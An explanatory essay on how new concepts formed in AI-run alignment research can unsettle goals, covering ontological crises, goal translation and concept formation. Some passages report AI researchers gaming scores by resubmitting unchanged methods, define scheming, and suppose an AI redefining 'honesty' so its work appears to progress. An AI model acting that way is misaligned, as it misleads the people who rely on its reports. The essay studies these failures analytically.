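# New Concepts in AI-Run Research and the Goals They Can Unsettle

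## Concepts, world models and goals: the background

Suppose a laboratory tells an AI researcher (an AI system that carries out research) to make a language model honest, meaning that the model says what it believes. During the work, the researcher replaces the concept of belief with several finer ones that predict the model's behaviour better: the answer the model gives when nobody presses it, the claim its internal representations mark as true, and the assumption it acts on. These can disagree, and the instruction does not specify which of them the model's statements should match.

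Every goal uses some set of concepts, and research often advances by changing concepts. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, an ontological crisis occurs when an agent's old goal is not well defined in its new concepts. The term comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which described an agent that replaces its picture of the world and then cannot evaluate anything, because its goal refers to items in the old picture.

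### Ontologies, world models and new concepts

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. Computer scientists borrowed the word for something more modest, a written list of classes and relations that a program can use. Gruber defined an ontology in 1993 as an "explicit specification of a conceptualization", and *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair* (2026) repeats his definition. Alignment researchers use the word more loosely, to mean the set of objects, properties and relations an agent uses to describe the world, whether or not anyone ever wrote them down.

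A world model is what an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. De Blanc treats "model" and "ontology" as the same thing, but it helps to distinguish them. The ontology is the vocabulary in which the world model makes predictions. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a system in which the parts are unusually easy to see. It explores unfamiliar interactive environments, given a list of possible actions but not their effects. It builds an ontology of objects, types, properties and relations from what it observes, works out rules for how these change when it acts, and keeps a separate list of guesses about the goal.

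Most learning updates an agent's world model without changing its ontology, as when someone finds that a door is locked. An ontology shift is a change in the ontology itself, as when someone who has never come across a lock works out that locks exist. Such a shift can make an agent much more capable. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes gains in capability as changes, presumably improvements, in the world model. He expects things to go badly wrong if the goals keep their original definitions while the world model changes.

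Concept formation is the creation of a new reusable category, variable or relation, as opposed to a new combination of old ones. Reusability matters because almost any label shortens the description of the one case it was invented for. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for a new concept. It must shorten the solutions to a whole family of problems by more than the length of its own definition, and it must make some problems solvable that nobody could have solved with the same effort before. "Number" passes, since it applies to apples, chairs and people alike. A footnote adds that concept formation need not produce a new word, because an old word can take on a new stable meaning. This case is awkward for goals because the text of a goal stays the same while its content changes.

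*What's a good ontology?* (srconstantin, 2015) argues that concepts are good or bad only relative to some goal, and that goals are relative to an ontology. If so, nobody can pick the right concepts first and the right goal afterwards. The post concludes that one builds a good ontology step by step, judging each version from within the previous one.

### Four forms of goal specification

A goal specification is whatever determines what an agent is to pursue. It can take at least four forms, and concepts enter each at a different point.

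A programmer can write the goal by hand as a formula over items in the agent's world model. The standard example, which the LessWrong page *ontology identification* works through, is a machine that maximises the amount of diamond in the universe, using a formula that counts carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The programmer has to understand the world model well enough to link every term in the formula to something in it, which may be impossible if the agent learned the model for itself. Ontology identification is the problem of finding the things the goal is meant to be about inside such a learned model. The formula would also fail if the agent later adopted a physics without basic atoms, because there would be nothing for it to count.

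Or people can give the agent an instruction in ordinary language, such as "make this model honest". The forum post *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* reports that machine-learning researchers once took goals to mean reward functions, so an instruction in English produced "a kind of type error". The field has since changed its ontology to admit instructions, though not, according to the post, in any principled way. The meaning of an instruction depends on how people use its words, and the system has to connect those words to its world model. This leaves more room for interpretation than a formula does, so an instruction can remain usable when the underlying theory changes, just as English speakers kept using the word "carbon" after physicists found the nucleus. But someone has to decide how the words apply to new cases, and the person who gave the instruction may not be there to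 do it.

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for a property nobody can measure directly. Alignment research depends on such metrics more than most fields do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why: nobody can safely place a very capable system where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a well-known proxy for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. They pressure a model to assert something false, then ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. The test counts the pressured statement as a lie if the neutral answers agree with one another and the statement contradicts them.

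A procedure like this still produces a number even if researchers change their minds about what belief is. They need the concept of belief to infer the property from that number. Ren and colleagues define a belief, for their purposes, as the consistent answer a model gives when not under pressure. A researcher who gives up that definition still has the score but no longer has the reason for caring about it.

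Finally, training can give a system a disposition to pursue something without anyone stating the goal. The relevant concepts are then the ones the system acquired in training, and nobody has a list of them. The page on ontology identification offers a human parallel. People evolved a built-in way of representing other people, and desires that attach to that representation. When they picture a person as an arrangement of atoms, those desires do not attach automatically. Even identifying what a trained disposition aims at is hard. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as goal-directed can depend on the observer's ontology.

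A change in a model's output also doesn't show, by itself, whether the model's internal representation of what is true has changed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), language models played characters with outdated beliefs. Prompts and ordinary fine-tuning changed the models' output but barely changed this internal representation. Two other kinds of training changed the representation too, one of them substantially.

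Working systems mix these forms. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), each AI researcher received a written briefing that described a behaviour to fix and set out rules. It also received a score to raise, computed from several benchmarks, and had whatever dispositions its training had left. The briefing, score and dispositions push the AI in roughly the same direction while the concepts stay fixed, but they may not after an ontology shift.

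### What a shift can do to a goal

An ontology can shift by adding a concept, as when a cook first hears of gluten. It can split one: a shopper who used to buy "milk" now tells cow's milk from oat milk. It can merge two, as when someone with a bird table learns that the brown birds and the black ones are the females and males of a single species. Or it can drop a concept altogether, which is what happens to most children with the tooth fairy. (It happens to physicists too: they gave up the luminiferous aether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled.)

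For a goal that someone held before the shift, there are four possible outcomes:

- The goal is untouched. The cook who wanted dinner on the table by seven wants exactly that after hearing of gluten.
- The goal is undefined. A man sets out to find his sister and learns that he never had one, an example adapted from Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*.
- The goal is ambiguous. A note says "buy milk", and the shelf holds both kinds.
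- The goal acquires a new interpretation. A son has promised to keep in touch with his mother, and some years later he counts a tap on "like" under her photographs as keeping the promise.

The same kind of shift can affect goals differently, depending on whether a goal's terms depend on the part of the ontology that changed and whether the old term has one obvious successor, several, or none. For example, splitting the concept "milk" does not affect the goal of a person who only wants bread.

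An agent whose goal is undefined or ambiguous in a new ontology has to attach the goal's old terms to items in that ontology, which is called rebinding. Sometimes common sense seems to settle how to do this. For example, a diamond-maker that discovers nuclear physics can take "carbon" to mean nuclei with six protons. But the old goal doesn't specify whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because whoever wrote it had no notion of neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The page on ontology identification concludes that rebinding partly decides a question of value.

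Reinterpretation deserves the most attention because it may leave no sign. An agent with an undefined goal may stall, and one with an ambiguous goal may ask for clarification, but an agent with a reinterpreted goal keeps working, perhaps very competently, and describes its goal in the same words as before. This is not always bad. Pärnpuu describes a Christian who loses her faith but still aims to help the poor, now out of ordinary decency. One could fairly say that her goal survived. The worse possibility is value drift, a change over time in what an agent actually pursues. We can't distinguish the two cases by the wording of the goal.

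Pärnpuu also doubts that this is all one problem. Some shifts change the level of detail, as when physics moves from atoms to subatomic particles. Others change the context while the level of detail stays the same. For example, a health-care system that defines human beings as purely biological organisms will serve its patients worse as they acquire artificial limbs and brain implants. He expects different cases to need different remedies, and the examples above are varied enough to give that view some support.

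### Gaming and disobedience

Two more familiar failures can be mistaken for an unsettled goal. The first is what Chen and colleagues call "reward hacking", which means exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. They monitored 1,601 runs of their AI researchers and excluded the 2.4 per cent in which they detected cheating. In some of the excluded runs, the AI researchers had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise in the scoring. The concept of an improvement had not changed, and a higher score due to noise clearly did not count as one. The second failure is what Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, which Pärnpuu also distinguishes from an unsettled goal. Here a system satisfies the wording of a goal but not the intention behind it, for example by paralysing people's faces to make them smile. Such a goal was badly specified from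 the start, whereas an unsettled goal is undermined by a later discovery.

The other familiar failure is deliberate disobedience, in which the agent understands the goal but refuses to pursue it, openly or in secret. Alignment researchers worry most about the secret kind, called scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as the covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. They set scheming aside and argue that AI-run alignment research could go badly wrong even if no agent schemes, because some of the work consists of judgements that people cannot reliably check.

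The distinction affects which remedies work. Better-guarded benchmarks make gaming harder, and monitoring may catch an agent that hides what it is doing. Neither helps much when an agent is trying to comply but there is no longer a fact about what would count as compliance. The categories can overlap. If a term in the goal has become ambiguous, an agent that picks the reading easiest to score well on is doing something close to gaming, but an outsider may have no neutral basis for calling it gaming.

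### Why the question has become practical

In 2016 Pärnpuu wrote that the problem had not yet troubled working computer scientists, because programmers either designed a system's representation themselves or stayed in control of it. Language models have changed that because they learn their representations from data. Some of them now also do research.

An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does research on making AI systems pursue intended goals. Chen and colleagues ran theirs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each system surveyed the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours. The systems made progress on all ten failures that the study covered, including deception. But people had chosen the failures and validated the benchmarks, so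 the concepts in the goal remained the ones people had set.

Bowkis and colleagues forecast a later stage in which AI agents themselves devise the research paradigms and metrics, and the safety assessments they write increasingly use concepts unfamiliar to people. Cao and Yang, writing in July 2026, argue that current systems search and recombine within a vocabulary supplied from outside and rarely decide on their own to expand it. If they are right, the hard version of the problem is still ahead, but a milder version may come sooner. According to the page on ontology identification, a more efficient way of representing the things an agent already deals with could be enough to unsettle its goal, even if the agent discovers no new physics.

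The evidence on these questions is of very different kinds. Formal theory can show, given assumptions about two ontologies, that a goal translates from one into the other or that no unique translation exists, but whether a real system meets those assumptions is a separate question. Philosophical argument can identify the premises needed to claim that an agent with new concepts will come to want new things. History offers cases in which a goal went through an ontology shift and later generations could judge the result, but people did the rebinding in those cases, slowly and with colleagues who could object. Experiments can isolate a cause. A tester can train a system on a goal, give it cases that its training concepts do not cover, and record what it does, though it remains unclear how far the finding applies to larger systems and less artificial goals. Records of AI research systems at work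 are the closest match to the honesty example. They can show how such systems treat the concepts and metrics that people give them, but they can reveal little about systems that replace those concepts until some system does so.

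## Theory: why research needs new concepts

New concepts can unsettle a goal only if researchers have some reason to adopt them. If researchers could do all their work by combining concepts they already had, an AI researcher could keep the vocabulary of its instructions permanently, and ontological crises would be rare.

Cao and Yang argue that research can't go on like that. They distinguish searching within a fixed vocabulary from changing the vocabulary. Someone who tries a thousand sorting programs in one programming language is searching. An example of changing the vocabulary is the invention of the matrix, which let people treat a table of numbers as a single object that they could add and multiply. Cao and Yang think two gaps keep current AI systems from changing the vocabulary on their own. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new concepts and making them stable enough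 to reuse. The verifier gap is the difficulty of deciding which new concepts to keep when the system's existing tests can't measure their value.

### When a new concept pays for itself

Cao and Yang judge a concept by its effect on description length, the number of bits it takes to write something down. Their test needs the following quantities:

- V is the existing vocabulary and π is the proposed concept, so V+π is the enlarged vocabulary.
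- F is a family of tasks, and f is any one task in it.
- B is the search budget, meaning how much computation the system may spend looking for a solution.
- L(π | V) is the length of the definition of π, written in the old vocabulary.
- L(f | V, B) is the length of the shortest solution to f that the system can find with vocabulary V and budget B. If it finds none, the length counts as infinite.

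With these quantities one can state Cao and Yang's two conditions exactly. Amortised compression means that the concept saves more bits than its definition costs:

L(π | V) + Σ L(f | V+π, B) < Σ L(f | V, B)

Each Σ sums the lengths over all tasks f in F. Feasibility extension requires F to include some tasks for which L(f | V, B) is infinite and L(f | V+π, B) is finite.

A concept might take 200 bits to define and shorten every solution from 100 bits to 70. Over ten tasks, the total is 200 + 700 = 900 bits with the concept and 1,000 without it. Over five tasks, the total is 200 + 350 = 550 bits with the concept and 500 without it. Because the concept saves 30 bits per task, it reduces the total only if there are at least seven tasks.

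Feasibility extension undermines the compression test. Any task that satisfies feasibility extension had an infinite length before, so the right-hand side of the inequality is infinite. Even a concept with a billion-bit definition would then pass the compression test, provided every task in F now had a solution. If even one task still had no solution, both sides would be infinite and no concept could pass. The compression test is therefore informative only if one applies it to tasks that were already feasible and counts the newly feasible ones separately. A concept might then fail on the old tasks but make new ones feasible, and the definition doesn't specify how to weigh the two.

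Whether research needs a new concept can also depend on the search budget. *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (2021), which comes from a branch of AI that learns logical rules from examples, calls a new term "necessary" if no available set of rules solves the problem without it. Unlike that definition, Cao and Yang's condition depends on how long the search takes, so a concept that is indispensable on one computer may be only a convenience on a much faster one.

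### Abbreviations and other new terms

Many new concepts are abbreviations that one can always replace with their definitions, so it is fair to ask whether research needs them.

Evidence from mathematics suggests that in practice it does. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, examined MathLib, a library of roughly 460,000 definitions, lemmas and theorems written in a language that a computer can check. They calculated how long each entry would be if everything it refers to were expanded down to the primitives. The median entry is 50 to 120 tokens long at almost any depth in the hierarchy, but its expanded length roughly doubles with each layer, and the longest expansion reaches about 10^104 primitive terms. These figures are upper limits, since a shorter proof from first principles may exist, and the library reflects the choices of the people who wrote it.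 But 10^104 is so large that the expansion would still be enormous even if the true figure were many orders of magnitude smaller. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) concludes that even AI agents a billion times faster than people would have to keep to mathematics that definitions can compress.

Abbreviations don't change what a goal means. If a goal uses the old vocabulary, anyone can in principle translate the new results back into that vocabulary. But people may lose the ability to check the results this way, because nobody can read 10^104 terms.

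Some new terms are not abbreviations for existing ones, as an example from logic shows. The usual axioms of arithmetic form an infinite list, and no finite list in the same vocabulary has the same consequences. The Kleene–Craig–Vaught theorem, which *On a question of Krajewski's* (2017) proves and extends, implies that adding some new terms makes possible a finite list with exactly the same consequences in the old vocabulary. These terms can't be abbreviations, because substituting their definitions would then give a finite list in the old vocabulary.

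Empirical science may have terms like this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) describes a view on which a theory's axioms determine what its terms mean. On this view, Newton's laws of motion, together with laws about particular forces such as gravitation, fix the meaning of "force". A goal that uses such a term depends on the theory, and if a new theory replaces it, there may be nothing to translate the term into.

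### Programs that build their own vocabulary

Machines can already form concepts in a limited setting. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that learns to write short programs from examples of what the programs should do. The system repeats three phases. In the "wake" phase, it searches for programs that solve its tasks. In the "abstraction" phase, it rewrites those solutions in equivalent forms to expose shared fragments, and adds a fragment to its library if this reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. In the "dreaming" phase, it trains a neural network, partly on problems it generates from the library, to predict which functions a new task is likely to need.

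The neural network is there because every new function gives the search one more option at each step, which description length doesn't capture. Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of a search as breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of plausible functions at each step and depth is the size of the program. With ten functions and a program six calls long, there are a million candidates. If an eleventh function shortens the program to four calls, there are only 14,641. For a task where the new function doesn't help and the program stays six calls long, the number rises to about 1.77 million. A concept that serves only one task therefore makes the others slightly harder, unless something steers the search away from it.

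DreamCoder builds new library functions from ones it has already learned. In one run it learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest element, used that to find the nth largest, and used that to sort. The sorting program takes five function calls in the learned vocabulary and 32 in the original one. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the 32-call version would take more than 10^72 years. DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent of 108 text-editing problems within ten minutes before learning and 79.6 per cent after. In another experiment it began with arithmetic and generic list operations and learned to express 93 per cent of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. In the process it built a general form for inverse-square laws, which covers both gravity and electrostatic force.

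All of these concepts are abbreviations in the starting language, and people supplied the tasks and the test of success. Cao and Yang rank systems from L0 to L3 by how much they control their own search, vocabulary and tests. Systems that improve programs against a fixed score are at L1. DreamCoder is at L2 because it extends its vocabulary but not its tests. No system is at L3, which would require revising both.

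Later systems have used language models to build libraries, but a library can grow without containing anything reusable. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined LEGO-Prover, which stores lemmas while it proves theorems. It had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but in the published logs only one appeared word for word in two solutions. When they stopped it from sharing anything between problems in a small test, it solved only one problem fewer. They attributed the system's good results mainly to its correction of its own mistakes. The models are now old, and the test problems may have had too little in common for a library to help. But *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) still reports that language models struggle on their own to pick abstractions that are neither too fine nor too coarse, and its agent is guided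 by hand-written examples.

Revising a library also means revising whatever depends on it. *VeriBase* (2026), a system that builds libraries of theorems for checking software, merges overlapping definitions and updates everything that uses them. In a formal library, a proof checker can then confirm that the theorems still hold. People have no comparable check for an instruction such as "make this model honest" when the concepts it depends on are revised.

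### Why it is hard to judge a new concept

Some ideas are hard to judge only because the results take a long time. A drug trial may last years, but researchers know in advance what would count as success. Cao and Yang regard this as the easier version of the verifier gap.

The problem is harder if the 200-bit concept, which saved too few bits over five tasks to offset its own length, would also let researchers pose and solve twenty questions that nobody can state without it. The compression test leaves out those questions, because F contains only tasks that the old vocabulary can express. Adding them to F doesn't help much, since there are no old solutions to compare the new ones with. Researchers would also have to decide whether the new questions are worth answering, and the standard they use may rely on the new concept.

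"Information", one of Cao and Yang's examples, shows how this happens. Engineers now call an error-correcting code good if it comes close to the channel's capacity, which they define in terms of information. Nobody could have used that standard to decide whether to adopt the concept, because the standard depends on it. But better codes also reduce errors on the line, which engineers could already count. Old standards can often be used to measure part of a new concept's value, though not all of it.

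*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies an intermediate case, in which learners must form abstractions one task at a time without knowing which tasks come next. They have to guess which abstractions will be useful, but the later tasks will show whether they guessed well.

One option is to let the system revise its own standards, as Douglas Lenat did in the early 1980s with Eurisko, a program that could change its own rules of thumb, including those that decided what was worth pursuing. Cao and Yang recount that some rules scored well by exploiting the measure that gave them credit. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had seemed to invent mathematical concepts, but he later concluded that much of this came from how he had encoded the mathematics, in which random changes to a program often produced something meaningful. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026)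 still lists the invention of concepts by machines as an unresolved problem. Cao and Yang suggest judging new concepts provisionally, by compression or by predictions on fresh data, and correcting those judgements as real outcomes come in.

### A target that moves with the vocabulary

Cao and Yang's more general account of intelligence bears directly on goals. They write Rₜ for a system's representation at step t, which includes its concepts, memories, tools and hypotheses. Gₜ is the target, and Dₜ(Rₜ, Gₜ) measures how far the representation is from it. At each step the system applies a transformation Tₜ, so that Rₜ₊₁ = Tₜ(Rₜ), and it aims to keep the sum of the distances small. They say that neither the target nor the measure of distance should stay fixed in open-ended work. Researchers often can't state the target in full until they have the concepts to express it.

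However, a distance can shrink in two ways. The system may get closer to its target, or it may change the target or the measure so that its current position counts as closer. The sum does not distinguish between these cases. An AI researcher that has split "belief" into three finer concepts could define honesty by whichever one the model's statements already match best, then correctly report progress by the new measure.

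Cao and Yang don't recommend this. They say new sub-goals and standards appear "until the target is achieved", which suggests that something persists throughout, and they warn that a system able to revise its evaluators may drift from its original objectives. But their formula has no symbol for the original objective. The formula would need a fixed goal, G₀, and a rule for interpreting it in each new vocabulary, and finding such a rule is the problem of rebinding.

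### The case for recombination

All of this matters less if good research mostly recombines known concepts, and there is evidence that invention does. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, studied US patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes that examiners assign to the technologies that make each invention new. About 77 per cent of patents combine at least two codes. New codes appeared much more slowly after about 1870, but new combinations kept appearing at a steady rate of about six for every ten patents. Youn and colleagues conclude that invention consists almost entirely of combining existing technologies.

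That may be too strong. When the Patent Office creates a code, it also applies it to older patents that used the same technology. This makes the technology's first appearance earlier, and the newest technologies may not have codes yet, so part of the slowdown could be an artefact. Counting codes also gives the transistor the same weight as a new kind of hinge. And patents cover inventions, whereas the concepts at issue here are mostly scientific. Cao and Yang accept that recombination produces much of what is new, and that the headline results of AI discovery come overwhelmingly from systems at L0 and L1, but they reply that someone had to invent the parts before anyone could combine them.

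The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished creativity that combines ideas or explores a conceptual space from creativity that transforms the space. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) objects that, in real cases, one can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only after fixing a starting point. DreamCoder's sorting function, for example, is a new concept relative to the library the system had a few rounds earlier, but a combination of old parts relative to the system's first primitives. For goals, though, the right starting point is the vocabulary in which someone stated the goal, because what matters is whether the research goes beyond it.

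By that standard, much research doesn't have this problem. Someone looking for a faster sorting routine may find a new algorithm, but it won't change what "faster" means. The goal is also fixed in a search for an alloy that melts above a given temperature, however many known metals the alloy combines. Even if a chemist invents a new class of reactions while looking for a cheaper way to make a particular molecule, the target molecule stays the same.

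An open-ended instruction to make a model honest offers no such protection, because the concept of belief may itself change during the work.

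## Theory: translating a goal into a new ontology

An agent that changes its ontology needs a rule for translating its old goal into the new ontology. De Blanc proposed one in the 2011 paper that introduced the ontological crisis. The rule works only for very small models, but their size lets a reader follow every step and find the point where somebody has to decide what the goal meant.

His motivating example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its ontology, the movement of atoms determines temperature, so the agent can work out how well any state of the world meets the goal. Someone then replaces this ontology with a quantum one, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. The agent may predict the region's behaviour better, but its formula for the goal no longer has any input.

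### De Blanc's method

De Blanc assumes that the goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to every state in the agent's ontology, with higher numbers for better states. He also assumes that the ontology is a finite-state model, which has a finite number of hidden states that the agent never observes directly. At each step, the agent acts, the model enters a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends only on the new state. Chance can affect both the new state and the observation.

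Two sorts of matrix describe the whole model:

- For each action x there is a transition matrix Tˣ. The column for a given state lists the probabilities of the states that can follow it when the agent does x.
- There is one output matrix, A. The column for a given state lists the probabilities of the observations the agent can receive there.

With n states, m actions and s observations, the model needs m transition matrices of size n × n and one output matrix of size s × n. Subscript 0 marks the old ontology and subscript 1 the new one. Both have the same possible actions and observations, because these depend on the agent's body and not on its theory of the world.

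The central object is a map, φ, from new states to old ones. It is stochastic: for each new state, it gives a probability distribution over old states. If U is the old utility function, the translated one is U∘φ, which means applying φ first and U second. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it:

U′(new state j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ · U(old state i)

The map runs from new states to old ones because the agent now has to evaluate the new states, and a map in this direction gives every one of them a utility. A map from old to new might leave some of them without one.

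De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are identical apart from labels, φ should match them state for state, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to such a match. He expects the models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

He looks for φ together with a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. With a good pair, each model can simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. Suppose φ translates a state in the new model into the old model, the old model predicts the effect of action x, and φ⁻¹ translates the result back. This should be close to the new model's direct prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should approximate T₁ˣ. In the other direction, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should approximate T₀ˣ. The models should also predict the same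 observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

For closeness he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the true distribution and q an approximation, then D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). This is zero when the two are the same, and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. For matrices he adds up the divergences of the columns, and he treats the T and A matrices as the true ones. The best maps are those that minimise the total:

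Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

This version follows de Blanc's prose rather than the formula printed in his paper, which has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the two observation terms. The dimensions in those products do not match. A₀φ has one row for each observation, but φ⁻¹ can only multiply a matrix with one row for each old state.

### When four cells become five

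De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc thinks the agent should obviously still go to the right end, although one could just about argue for the cell before it, since the corridor is longer than expected. He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which means starting from random values and keeping small changes that reduce the total. Different runs stopped at different answers, and he kept the best of ten. Its φ is as follows, where each column shows how one new cell translates into old cells:

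| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The observations determine how φ translates the end cells. Only old cell 1 looks like a left end, so translating new cell 1 into any other cell would give the wrong predicted observation and increase the total. The new middle cell has no obvious counterpart, and φ divides it almost equally between old cells 2 and 3.

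The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying them by φ gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent goes to the right end, as it should.

When the new middle cell is translated into the old ontology and back, it returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and otherwise usually ends up as one of its neighbours. De Blanc's claim that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it is therefore too strong for this cell. Predictions made through the old model are also rough. An agent that moves right from the new middle cell is certain to reach new cell 4, but predicting the move through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of about 0.36 and the right end about 0.50. Some error is unavoidable because crossing the old corridor takes three moves and crossing the new one takes four.

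The right end was also an easy goal to translate, because the agent gets an observation there that it gets nowhere else. Suppose the designer had instead told the agent to stand in the third cell. The old utilities would be 0, 0, 1 and 0, and multiplying them by the same φ would give 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The agent would go to new cell 4, so the translation would have changed "third cell" to "second cell from the right".

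New cell 4 is correct if the designer wanted the agent to wait one step short of the end. But if the designer wanted it to stand next to a charging socket two steps from the left end, the correct answer is new cell 3, which gets less than half the utility of new cell 4. For the goal "second cell", the values are 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, which amounts to "second from the left". In effect, the method counts from whichever end is nearer.

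A better search would not solve this, because the map depends only on the two models, and neither contains the reason for choosing the third cell. The map is therefore the same for every goal and every designer. Pärnpuu describes the task as connecting ontologies to a system's goals so that a change of ontology does not change a goal's effect. But in the old corridor, "two steps from the left" and "one step from the right" had the same effect, so the designer had no reason to say which one mattered and may never have thought about it.

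### Objections to the translated goal

Colthurst (2013) made two objections to de Blanc's method. The smaller one is that an agent shouldn't have to construct φ, because the evidence that leads it to adopt a new ontology will usually also suggest how the new ontology relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with a rule for combining velocities.

This is often true, and it would make the search much easier. But evidence about how two theories correspond doesn't always settle how a goal should translate. An example from forum discussions of ontological crises is an agent that wants to maximise pleasure over time and then learns about relativity, in which clocks in relative motion disagree. The same physics can give the agent reasons for opposite choices, depending on how it measures pleasure over time. If it measures duration by clocks on Earth, it has a reason to put happy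 people on very fast ships, because they will stay happy for longer by those clocks. If it counts the pleasure each person has experienced by some date on Earth, it has a reason to keep them at home.

Colthurst's larger objection is that U∘φ may be well defined but still not be what the agent should want. Suppose an agent knows of ten positions on a line, numbered 0 to 9, and prefers higher numbers, so that U(x) = x. It then discovers that there are 100 positions, and each old one covers ten of them. Under U∘φ, positions 30 to 39 are all worth 3, and position 40 is worth 4. The agent therefore has no reason to move from 31 to 39, though we would expect it to prefer 39. Colthurst would prefer a smooth function such as x/10.

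A reader replied that de Blanc's φ is stochastic, so the translated utilities are averages and need not jump. The corridor example partly supports this. If the agent prefers cells further to the right, with old utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the translated utilities are 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3. They have no flat stretches, but each of the two middle steps is worth about half as much as a step at either end. Evenly spaced values would be 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. So a stochastic map can smooth a goal, but it doesn't guarantee the shape the designer would have chosen.

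Colthurst's own solution is to give the agent preferences about utility functions, which he calls meta-preferences. Among the functions whose averages match the old utilities, the agent would choose the one its meta-preferences rank highest. It might favour functions that are smooth, symmetrical or simple to compute. (In his example the result would strictly be (x − 4.5)/10, but that ranks every position in the same order as x/10.) He admits that not all meta-preferences can be derived from mathematics. If a robot is cautious about gambling with one resource and then discovers another, someone must have decided whether it should be equally cautious with the new one, or the robot may behave in ways its designer didn't expect.

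Other readers asked why de Blanc used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric, and whether it made sense to look for an algorithm while so many philosophical questions were open. The asymmetry is defensible, since each term compares a prediction with a model that he treats as true, but a different measure might select a different φ and therefore a different goal. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. He also left continuous models for others to work on, so the method does not cover a classical description of moving atoms like the one in his temperature example.

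### The diamond maximiser

In the corridor example, somebody wrote down both ontologies. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on an alignment wiki, considers what happens when nobody has. Its example is the diamond-maximising machine. To set aside practical limits, it assumes the machine has unlimited computing power.

The obvious starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. In the version that Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) sets out, each hypothesis is a program, and its initial weight halves with every extra bit of length. AIXI updates the weights as observations come in, then acts to maximise expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments with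 those initial weights, although other agents can do better in particular environments.

Someone who wants AIXI to maximise diamond instead of reward has to find the diamonds in its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that takes in AIXI's actions and predicts what its sensors will receive. If AIXI has a webcam, one can compare those predictions with the webcam's signal, but there is no rule for interpreting the rest of the program. One program might contain a model of every atom, in an unknown format. Another, in an example from Arbital, might simulate a universe containing a superintelligent civilisation and get its predictions by having that civilisation guess the webcam's next bit. To count diamonds with this program, one would have to find the civilisation, work out how it thinks, and hope that it had kept track of diamonds in the world outside the simulation.

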